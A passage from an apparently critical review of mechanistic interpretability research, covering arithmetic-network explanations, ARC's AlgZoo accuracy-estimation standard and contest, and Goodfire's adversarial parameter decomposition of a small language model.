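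Anyone could run all 14,400 input pairs, which ruled out disputes about unusual cases. But this couldn't decide between the accounts, because they all predict the right answers. Researchers had to look for differences inside the networks, which was easier because mathematicians had already listed every subgroup and representation of these groups.

The claims also had to be precise enough to test. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the neurons multiply these matrices, so Stander and colleagues knew what to look for when they checked. If the claim had been only that the networks use the structure of the group, every later finding would have been consistent with it.

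Even under these conditions, correcting the explanations was slow and difficult. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why their interpretation differed from the earlier one. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, still describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered".

### Refutation or refinement?

McCracken and colleagues say that the coset results refuted the claim that networks multiply matrices for every group. That seems fair, because Chughtai and colleagues had named a particular operation, others searched for it, and the best current account of these networks doesn't include it. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock explanation has been refuted in a similar way, since the multiplication that distinguished it from the pizza doesn't take place before the neurons.

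The later work can be seen as refining the earlier explanations, because the original observations have held up. Later researchers still find waves at a few frequencies in the addition networks. In the group networks, Wu and colleagues confirmed both the link to matrix representations and the constant activity on cosets, even in the networks they couldn't otherwise explain. They present their work as a step towards unifying the earlier accounts, and it would have been much harder without those accounts. Yip and colleagues filled a gap in the account of addition without disputing the frequencies.

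The reports of patterns in the weights needed refining, but the proposed matrix multiplication was wrong. The claims to have fully reverse engineered a network are false if the accounts missed an important part of the mechanism, even if everything they included is correct. Wu and colleagues were more careful and claimed to understand only about half of the networks they had trained.

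## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters: a numerical standard for full understanding

The teams that claimed to have fully reverse engineered an arithmetic network had no agreed measure of "fully", so critics could show that an explanation was incomplete only by finding what it missed. ARC proposed a measure in January 2026, when it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding a particular number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into trying to understand another with 432 and failed. Language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC regards understanding the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

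For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, one deduced from the weights rather than inferred from its performance on sampled inputs. Suppose a network reads 100 zeros and ones and outputs 0 or 1, and nothing yet found in its weights suggests that it ever outputs 1. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone estimating from this sample would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. In ARC's version of this example, the results change the mechanistic estimate only for the hundred inputs tested, so the estimated average output stays almost at zero until someone finds the reason for the 1s.

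A mechanistic estimate can also be useless. For example, if a network has to choose one of ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

### Counting bits of surprise

One score, surprise accounting, measures how much luck an explanation leaves in the story. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total for an explanation is

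$$\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise of the outputs falls to $256\times\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106 bits, and the new total is about 107.

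A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. To establish this, we check 22 more yes-or-no facts about the gates, at one bit each. After that, the output is no longer surprising, and the total is 23 bits.

This scoring penalises the freedom that makes an explanation hard to refute. If someone tries 1,000 values for a constant and keeps the one that gives the right accuracy, the choice adds about ten bits. A printout of the weights has a high total for the same reason, but the scoring doesn't rule it out. ARC accepts even a lookup table as an explanation if nothing has a lower total, as might happen with a network that has only memorised facts.

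By this standard, a network is fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Roughly, if one in a thousand random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained ones, training supplied about ten bits of optimisation. When the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### Matching random sampling

The other score compares an estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs typically measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and running it on a million narrows the error to about 0.02 points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as the 10,000 runs has to be at least as accurate as they are.

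ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Write $\theta$ for a network's weights, $M_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$, $\pi$ for the explanation and $G$ for the algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate. In a first version, $G$ may use as much computing power as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error has to satisfy

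$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights.

ARC points out that this version has a loophole, because the explanation could consist of the answer, which $G$ could copy out. In the corrected version, $G$ receives a randomly chosen part of the input and has to estimate the average over the rest. Its errors only have to be small on average over these random choices, but there are too many possible choices for the explanation to list every answer. For AlgZoo, ARC suggests the simpler safeguard of adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network. This also prevents a method from scoring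 well through one lucky guess.

ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that a large departure from a naive estimate must have a cause. Suppose a network with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 on 49% of the $2^{100}$ input combinations, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Over so many combinations, the gap can't be chance. Different parts of the network may reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the network happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those ten inputs, and $G$ can check the combinations.

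The conjecture is hard to refute. It says that a good estimator and a good explanation exist, so failing to find them doesn't count against it. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A particular estimate is much easier to refute, because anyone who can run the network can check whether it is too high or too low. By contrast, the weak guarantees of Gross and colleagues' compact proofs were hard to interpret. ARC's estimates for the maximum-finding network approximate the small errors instead of bounding them, and come much closer to the network's true accuracy.

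### Ten parameters, about 40 bits

The ten-weight network described at the start belongs to a family that ARC trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence. In a sequence of two, that is the smaller number. The trained network, unlike the handwritten version, makes about one error in 13,000 when both numbers are drawn from a standard bell curve, and ARC's explanation accounts for this error rate.

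We can rescale the neurons of the trained network, without changing what it computes, until its input weights are +1 and −1 like those of the handwritten one. The other weights then have the same signs as in the handwritten version but different sizes. If $x$ is the left number and $y$ the right, the score for "right" minus the score for "left" always has the form

$$\Delta=ax-by,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive and depend only on which neurons are on. The network is correct if $\Delta$ is positive when $x$ is larger and negative when $y$ is larger. There are six cases, and A′ and B′ are again the two neurons' values after the second number:

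| Left number | Right number | Neurons on at the end | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Well above it | A′ | $a<b$ |
| Positive | Close to it | Both | $a\approx b$ |
| Positive | Well below it | B′ | $a>b$ |
| Negative | Well above it | A′ | $a>b$ |
| Negative | Close to it | Both | $a\approx b$ |
| Negative | Well below it | B′ | $a<b$ |

When only one neuron is on, the answer is always right. On (3, 8), for example, $\Delta$ is $3a-8b$, which has to be negative because $b$ is larger than $a$. On (−3, −1), $\Delta$ is $-3a+b$, which is negative because $a$ is larger than $b$.

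All the errors therefore come from pairs in which $a$ and $b$ agree to within about one part in 2,048. If the left-hand number is 3, for example, the network goes wrong only when the right-hand number is within about 0.0015 of it, on one particular side.

To turn this into an error rate, plot each pair of numbers as a point. Bell-curve inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The network changes its answer along a line that differs from $x=y$ by about 1/4,096 of a radian, once for positive numbers and once for negative ones. The share of inputs that fall in the gap is

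$$\frac{2\times 1/4096}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well, because it would meet an error only about once in 13,000.

ARC checked the signs of ten weights and whether each of four of those weights was larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, which accounts for 14 bits of surprise. Comparing $a$ with $b$ in the four cases where one neuron is on adds 4 bits, and finding twice that $a$ and $b$ agree to one part in $2^{11}$ adds 22. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains about the accuracy.

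ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make $a$ and $b$ nearly equal, and concludes that it fully understands the network. The conclusion is believable, but the numbers are less exact than they look. ARC judged the amount of optimisation without measuring it, and the bit count depends on how concisely the explanation is written. In the four cases with one neuron on, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is the size of one of the four weights already checked, so those comparisons seem to add no bits, and the total could be 36. Four bits hardly matter here, but in a larger network it might be difficult to tell an incomplete explanation from a complete one that is written wastefully.

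### Thirty-two parameters and a more hesitant claim

Checking the cases one by one soon stops working, because their number grows like the number of leaves in a decision tree, and checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain. ARC already considers this approach inadequate for the next network, which has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate.

The researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. The handwritten ten-weight network illustrates the idea with an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of A and B, so anyone who has checked the positive left-hand numbers has also checked the negative ones. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, and using one reduces computation and surprise but makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. ARC's two estimates for the 32-parameter network use different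 symmetries and need different amounts of computing power.

The result roughly matches sampling. ARC's researchers think they "more-or-less" have a full understanding, though this is less clear to them than for the smaller network. They also used the analysis to write a better network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### Why the account of the 432-parameter network fails

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable and found two, numbered 2 and 4, that keep track of the largest number so far. They receive almost nothing from the other 14. When a new number $x$ arrives, they update approximately as follows:

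$$N_2'=\max(0,\,N_2+N_4),\qquad N_4'=\max(0,\,x-N_2-N_4).$$

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, if it does. On the sequence 3, 5, 4, 8:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Three more neurons use these two. Neuron 7 gives the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but with one recent number left out of the maximum. This is useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only if the one left out was the largest.

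ARC extended this idea to all ten positions in a handwritten network with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. This network shows one way to do the task, but it doesn't explain how the trained network does it. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the handwritten one. Most of the 11 neurons outside the group have many strong connections and no simple description. The formulas for the five neurons in the group are approximations, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons.

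The description of neurons 2 and 4 is a good partial explanation. It is easy to test and appears to be about right. In many interpretability papers, five readable neurons and a working reconstruction would be the main result. ARC counts the explanation as incomplete because nobody can calculate 95.3%, or anything near it, from what the researchers found. It challenged other researchers to design a method that does this as efficiently as sampling, and said that success on most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

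### Replies from readers

Readers of the announcement on the forum LessWrong started work on the network. One studied four neurons, including three of ARC's five, and modelled their input from earlier neurons using the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The model explained 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets. The reader called this far from complete by ARC's standards, because they had not examined ten other neurons and it was unclear how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

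Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, so no large part of it is idle. He described the network's internal state as moving along a spiral as it reads the sequence, with the angle on the spiral representing a position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

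ARC said Keane seemed to be getting close and asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. Keane then found that after the network receives a large number, the pattern of which neurons are on is fairly stable. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps combine into one linear calculation determined by the weights.

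This answered part of the request, but Keane didn't post an accuracy estimate. An early finding shows how much might still be missing. When Keane set all but the two largest parameters to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so an explanation of that simplified network would predict no errors. The real network gets 4.7% of sequences wrong, and those errors must depend on the other eight parameters.

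Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. When ARC announced a different contest in May 2026, it still described this kind of estimation as hard for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

### An accurate estimate that nobody understands

An explanation can meet this standard without being readable, and ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to understand a network by reading the explanation. It matters less for ARC's purpose of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the estimated probabilities.

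Accuracy is also a single number, for a single distribution of inputs. The 1-in-13,000 figure holds for bell-curve inputs, which are rarely larger than 3 or 4. If the left-hand number is 1,000, the same network can be wrong whenever the right-hand one is within about 0.5 of it. ARC's explanation of the ten-weight network predicts this, because it describes the answer for every pair of numbers, but that doesn't improve its score. An explanation that got the average right and the individual inputs wrong would score equally well. For example, it might predict errors when the largest number comes first, although they really occur when it comes last. Testing on noisy copies of the weights makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. ARC says it ultimately wants to estimate any quantity of interest, which would answer this objection, but it can't yet estimate even one for the 432-parameter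 network.

### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's main results since then concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, studies MLPs without attention. The task is to estimate a network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running it.

The method follows the distribution of possible values from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another. If both inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. After the ReLU, the neuron's average is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. In later layers, the totals are only roughly bell-shaped and the neurons' values are related to one another. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which include means, variances and covariances,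 as well as statistics that describe how three or more values vary together.

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the time needed to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling and $n/\varepsilon^2$ for the best version of this method. The theorem holds on average over random weights as the width grows without limit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the advantage also appears at realistic sizes. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code. These versions also estimated the probabilities of some events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error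 of under 30%.

These are strong results about estimation, but they provide little evidence that anyone can explain a trained network. Random weights contain no learned mechanism, so the explanation $\pi$ can be left empty. The method works because it can ignore most of the ways many neurons might vary together. Training can make a few of these matter a great deal, and ARC expects that its algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track. That advice would be the explanation, and it is what someone would have to find for the 432-parameter network.

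### A contest that sampling was winning

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on it, again using networks with random weights. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC said it strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes one that runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spread very evenly over a sphere. On the 50 public test networks, it scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. Because "mechanistic" is undefined, it is unclear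 whether this method qualifies. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits isn't entirely correct, is that a mechanistic method draws no random samples. Nygaard's method meets that test, but it still infers a network's average from examples.

An account by the entrant jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311, suggests that poor execution wasn't the reason the formula-based methods were losing. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, which is possible only in a test, and calculated that even this would have come about fifth. Two teams discovered that multiplying the formula's answer by roughly 0.992 made it three times better, and nobody can explain why. This counts as progress under a score based on error and computation used, but surprise accounting would count the constant's digits against the explanation. ARC seems to have a similar reservation about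 such constants. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it expresses less interest in fine-tuned constants and in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

For the second phase, which accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change is reasonable, because ARC's theorem is about wide networks and doesn't guarantee success at 32 layers. But a win for those methods in the second phase would be weaker evidence than a win in the first. A loss wouldn't refute ARC's stated expectation either, because that expectation concerns the best possible algorithm, and the contest ranks only the algorithms people submit.

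## A decomposition of a language model's weights, tested by adversarial ablation

ARC couldn't explain a network of 432 weights to its own standard. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has instead worked on dividing a model's weights into parts simple enough to study one at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a text collection called the Pile. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

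Goodfire presents VPD as a way to understand a model's computations, not only their inputs and outputs. VPD decomposes the model's own weights, including those in the attention layers, whereas Anthropic's transcoders replace the model's MLPs with a different network. Any combination of VPD's parts is therefore a set of weights that fits the original architecture.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole model. They hope that explanations of single inputs, written in terms of these parts, can add up to broader explanations and eventually to a complete one.

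### Many ways to split a matrix

VPD writes each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix measures how far the input points in one direction and adds that amount of one fixed output. Here is a small matrix split into two rank-one parts in two different ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

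The matrix turns the input (5, 0) into (10, 0). In the split with the zeros, one part produces all of this output. In the other split, the parts produce (5, 7.5) and (5, −7.5), so we need both. Both splits add up exactly to the matrix, as do infinitely many others, so an exact sum is no evidence that a split reflects how the model works.

VPD therefore has four requirements. The parts must sum to the model's weights. The model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. Each part should also be simple.

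Most of this method comes from two earlier ones by overlapping teams. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) interviews one of the researchers about the first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes its successor, which also looks for a few simple parts that sum to the weights, and removes unneeded parts at random. Researchers used both methods mainly on toy models.

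### What the sum leaves open

In practice the parts never add up exactly, so Bushnaq and colleagues define a correction term for each matrix $W$:

$$\Delta = W-\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. Adding $\Delta$ makes the sum exact whatever the parts are, just as the error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee an exact match. But VPD always classes the correction term as unneeded, so the tests remove it along with other unneeded parts, and a correction term that did much of the work would show up as damage.

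Treating the whole network as one part would also satisfy the sum requirement. It would satisfy two of the other requirements too, because one is the smallest possible number of parts and nothing is left over to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that only the simplicity requirement rules it out.

Simplicity is the least well-founded requirement. Restricting parts to rank one isn't enough, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. The researchers therefore penalise parts that the model needs often. A part needed at 500 of 1,000 positions in a text adds about 4,480 units to the penalty, while two parts needed at 250 positions each add about 3,990 together, so training favours putting the two mechanisms in separate parts. The researchers arrived at this penalty largely by trial and error, and say that nobody has a principled general measure of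 how simple a part's computation is.

### Removing parts in any combination

Suppose that on some input, part A raises the score for a word by 4 and part B lowers it by 4. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an account that lists both as unneeded would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once. But removing only B raises the score by 4, and halving B raises it by 2. Under VPD's stricter requirement, both parts count as needed on this input.

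The weaker test is easy to cheat. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate part for every sentence in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that sentence when all other parts are off. Anyone could write this lookup table without examining the model's weights. It would pass perfectly if the test kept only the part assigned to each sentence, but if other parts could stay on, they would interfere and ruin the output.

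To apply the stricter requirement, VPD gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The test then multiplies the part by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. If the decomposition is right, the output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the $r$ values.

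A second neural network predicts the importances from the model's activations. Based on the dimensions the researchers list, it has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. Its choice of which parts to keep for each input can itself carry information about the answer, much as a complex alignment map can perform computation that is credited to the algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They say that if they had trained the method to match the model with only the needed parts on, near-perfect scores would have been trivial to get and would not have meant that the parts captured more of the model's computation. Letting the other parts vary makes it harder for the second network to convey the answer through its choice of parts, because it can guarantee that certain parts stay on but not that the others stay off.

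### Ten thousand parts, 205 at a time

The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. At an average position in the text, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. The decomposition covers 28 million weights and leaves out the embedding matrices, which contain more than half of the model's weights.

The list of parts isn't a short description of all 28 million weights. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix, so the parts in use take somewhere between 15 million and 38 million numbers. The description is shorter for an individual input, where 205 parts amount to at most about 3% of the weights. The figure of 205 depends partly on a penalty on importance that the researchers tuned. A heavier penalty gives fewer needed parts but a worse match to the model.

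They measured the match by cross-entropy loss on held-out text:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the correction terms | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
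| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Training compute recovered is the share of training that the original model had completed when its loss matched the reduced model's. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so a rise of 0.01 in loss lowers the compute recovered by 18 percentage points, and a rise of 0.23 lowers it by 88.

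This measure is harsher than the usual one, which places the loss on a scale from the original model's loss to the loss after deleting the component entirely. Deletion does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In the forum thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Bushnaq calls the usual measure's results misleadingly big. Someone in the thread also warns that a good score isn't sufficient, because using the network's own neurons gives perfect reconstruction.

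The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. They replaced all the layers of their model and still recovered 8% to 27%, but GPT-4 is so much larger and better trained that the comparison is not very informative.

In the table, the model recovers about 12% of its training compute with the supposedly unneeded parts off, 27% with them on at random strengths, and 82% with all of them fully on. Each of these parts may contribute very little, but together they make a large difference to how well the model predicts text. Even a completely accurate account of the 205 needed parts would therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

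### Searching for the worst removal

Random removals can miss rare combinations that badly damage the model's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random removals alone, a deliberate search could find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing. They therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r$ values to push the altered model's output as far as possible from the original's.

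The optimiser starts from some setting of the $r$ values, calculates which small changes would increase the KL divergence from the original model, makes those changes and repeats. It can weaken or remove the correction terms, and it can weaken or remove each part in proportion to how unneeded that part supposedly is, so it can't change a part with importance 1. During training it took three steps per batch of text and carried its settings over to the next batch, which saved computation. In the evaluation it started afresh and took many more steps, so that the decomposition couldn't pass just because training had left the optimiser stuck at settings that barely increased the divergence.

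The researchers ran the evaluation on 128 held-out passages of 512 tokens each:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, removing parts that the decomposition classes as unneeded makes the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more.

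This is about as good a test as a decomposition could have, because the passages were new, the adversary was stronger than the one used in training, and the result could have come out either way. The decomposition does not meet the literal requirement that the model can do without any combination of the unneeded parts.

### How much failure would refute it?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against taking the requirement literally, because a correct decomposition could fail it too. Models can hold more mechanisms than they have neurons, and the mechanisms not in use still add a little noise. Like the small errors that complicated Gross and colleagues' proofs, this noise mostly cancels out unless it all pushes in the same direction. An adversary could align the noise by removing every idle mechanism that lowers a score and keeping every one that raises it. The model would then break even though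 only idle mechanisms had been removed.

The argument is sound, so the researchers restricted the adversary in the evaluation. The adversary must use the same $r$ values for every passage in the batch, so it can't adapt them to the noise in one passage. They think a setting that does damage across many passages indicates a systematic flaw.

But the divergences of 25 and 40 come from tests of this restricted kind, so the argument about noise doesn't obviously apply to them. Noise might still explain part of the result, since the adversary has almost 39,000 values to adjust and only about 65,000 tokens to fit them to. Testing the most damaging settings on fresh passages would help to settle this, because if the damage carried over, noise peculiar to the batch couldn't be the cause.

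Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting with removals that someone might actually want to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, and asking whether the decomposition is reliable for those. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it doesn't include a number of steps or a level of divergence at which they would reject the decomposition. They treat the result at 320 steps as a reason to improve the method.

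The adversarial test can produce a bad score, but no score counts as a refutation until someone sets a limit. Parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of some toy models, so the researchers could set a limit by running the same search on those correct decompositions. If the divergence there stayed below 2, for example, a divergence of 40 for the language model would be hard to explain as noise. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they checked that circuits compiled into small models could pass their tests.

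### A six-part explanation of "her"

The adversary is more clearly useful for explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would keep this prediction, once with an adversary and once without.

| Probability of "her" | Six parts, found without an adversary | 150 parts, found with one |
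|---|---|---|
| Other parts off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts set by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the six-part explanation, four parts carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The explanation also works for "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which suggests that it omits parts that favour other words. The adversary can switch those parts back on, which reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero.

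A similar explanation of how the model closes an angle bracket led to a wrong prediction about the original model. With the other parts turned off, removing the second layer's attention parts left the probability of the closing bracket near 1. In the original model, the same removal lowered it from 0.547 to 0.015.

The researchers say in the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that these cases cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which don't use an adversary. The doubt seems justified for any circuit presented as the full mechanism, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that a circuit is sufficient when everything else is off. Wang and colleagues had already searched for damaging removals in 2022, and their indirect object circuit also did badly.

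The 150-part version holds up much better, but nobody has explained it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced its two strongest pathways and did not try to understand the rest. They also note that diagrams like these show how strongly one part influences another but not the rule that connects them, so no one could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. They conclude that their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete.

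### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did under three ways of counting units. The comparison favoured VPD, though, because its training rewards matching the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead.

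VPD did have a different advantage, which was that its results varied less between test conditions than those of transcoders trained on the final output. One can test a replacement layer on clean inputs from the original model or on inputs that already contain errors from earlier replacements. A replacement that truly copied each layer would do about equally well on both, but these transcoders did well mainly under the conditions they had trained for.

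Transcoders tend to split a general feature into many narrow ones when allowed more features, so the list of features depends partly on how many the researcher allows. Bushnaq and colleagues predicted that VPD wouldn't do this, because narrow parts that overlap would interfere with one another whenever the adversarial ablation left them on. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available. The number in use could easily have grown with the number available, but it hardly changed. This suggests that the model's weights determine how many parts the method finds, rather than the number available, although the choice of penalties still has an influence.

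VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several passages in which a part was needed and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't belong. VPD did comparatively well only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Heap and colleagues found that features of untrained networks can also have accurate descriptions, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a part is a learned mechanism.

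### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

If a part does only one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a part in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model should then complete emoticons as surprised faces, and its predictions on other text should stay the same.

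The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, small adjustments to the same matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples did less damage to nearby text than the hand edit but more to text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did less damage than the hand edit to both.

This is independent evidence, because the decomposition was trained only by weakening and removing parts, never by giving one a new output. The edit could have done nothing, or it could have put an "o" after every colon. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, choosing emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The edit also tests only the part's reading direction, which it shows detects emoticons. Because the researchers overwrote the writing direction, the edit doesn't show what the part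 contributed before. At least five other parts in the same matrix had similar descriptions, and the edit doesn't show how their functions differ.

### Responses since May 2026

The researchers say in the announcement that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for models that people care about. A reader commenting on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* questioned whether the method relies too heavily on parts that matter for only a few tokens. The mechanisms most worth finding, such as one that made a model deceptive, might be active nearly all the time.

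One of the researchers replied that VPD can find such parts. It found a pair that makes the model attend to the previous word, and the model needs both at more than 96% of positions. The researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if the model used them all on every token. In theory it should be able to separate them if their use differs at all, but the researcher didn't know how well it would do this in practice. This limit is hard to detect from outside, because two mechanisms that are always active could share a part without making any of the scores worse.

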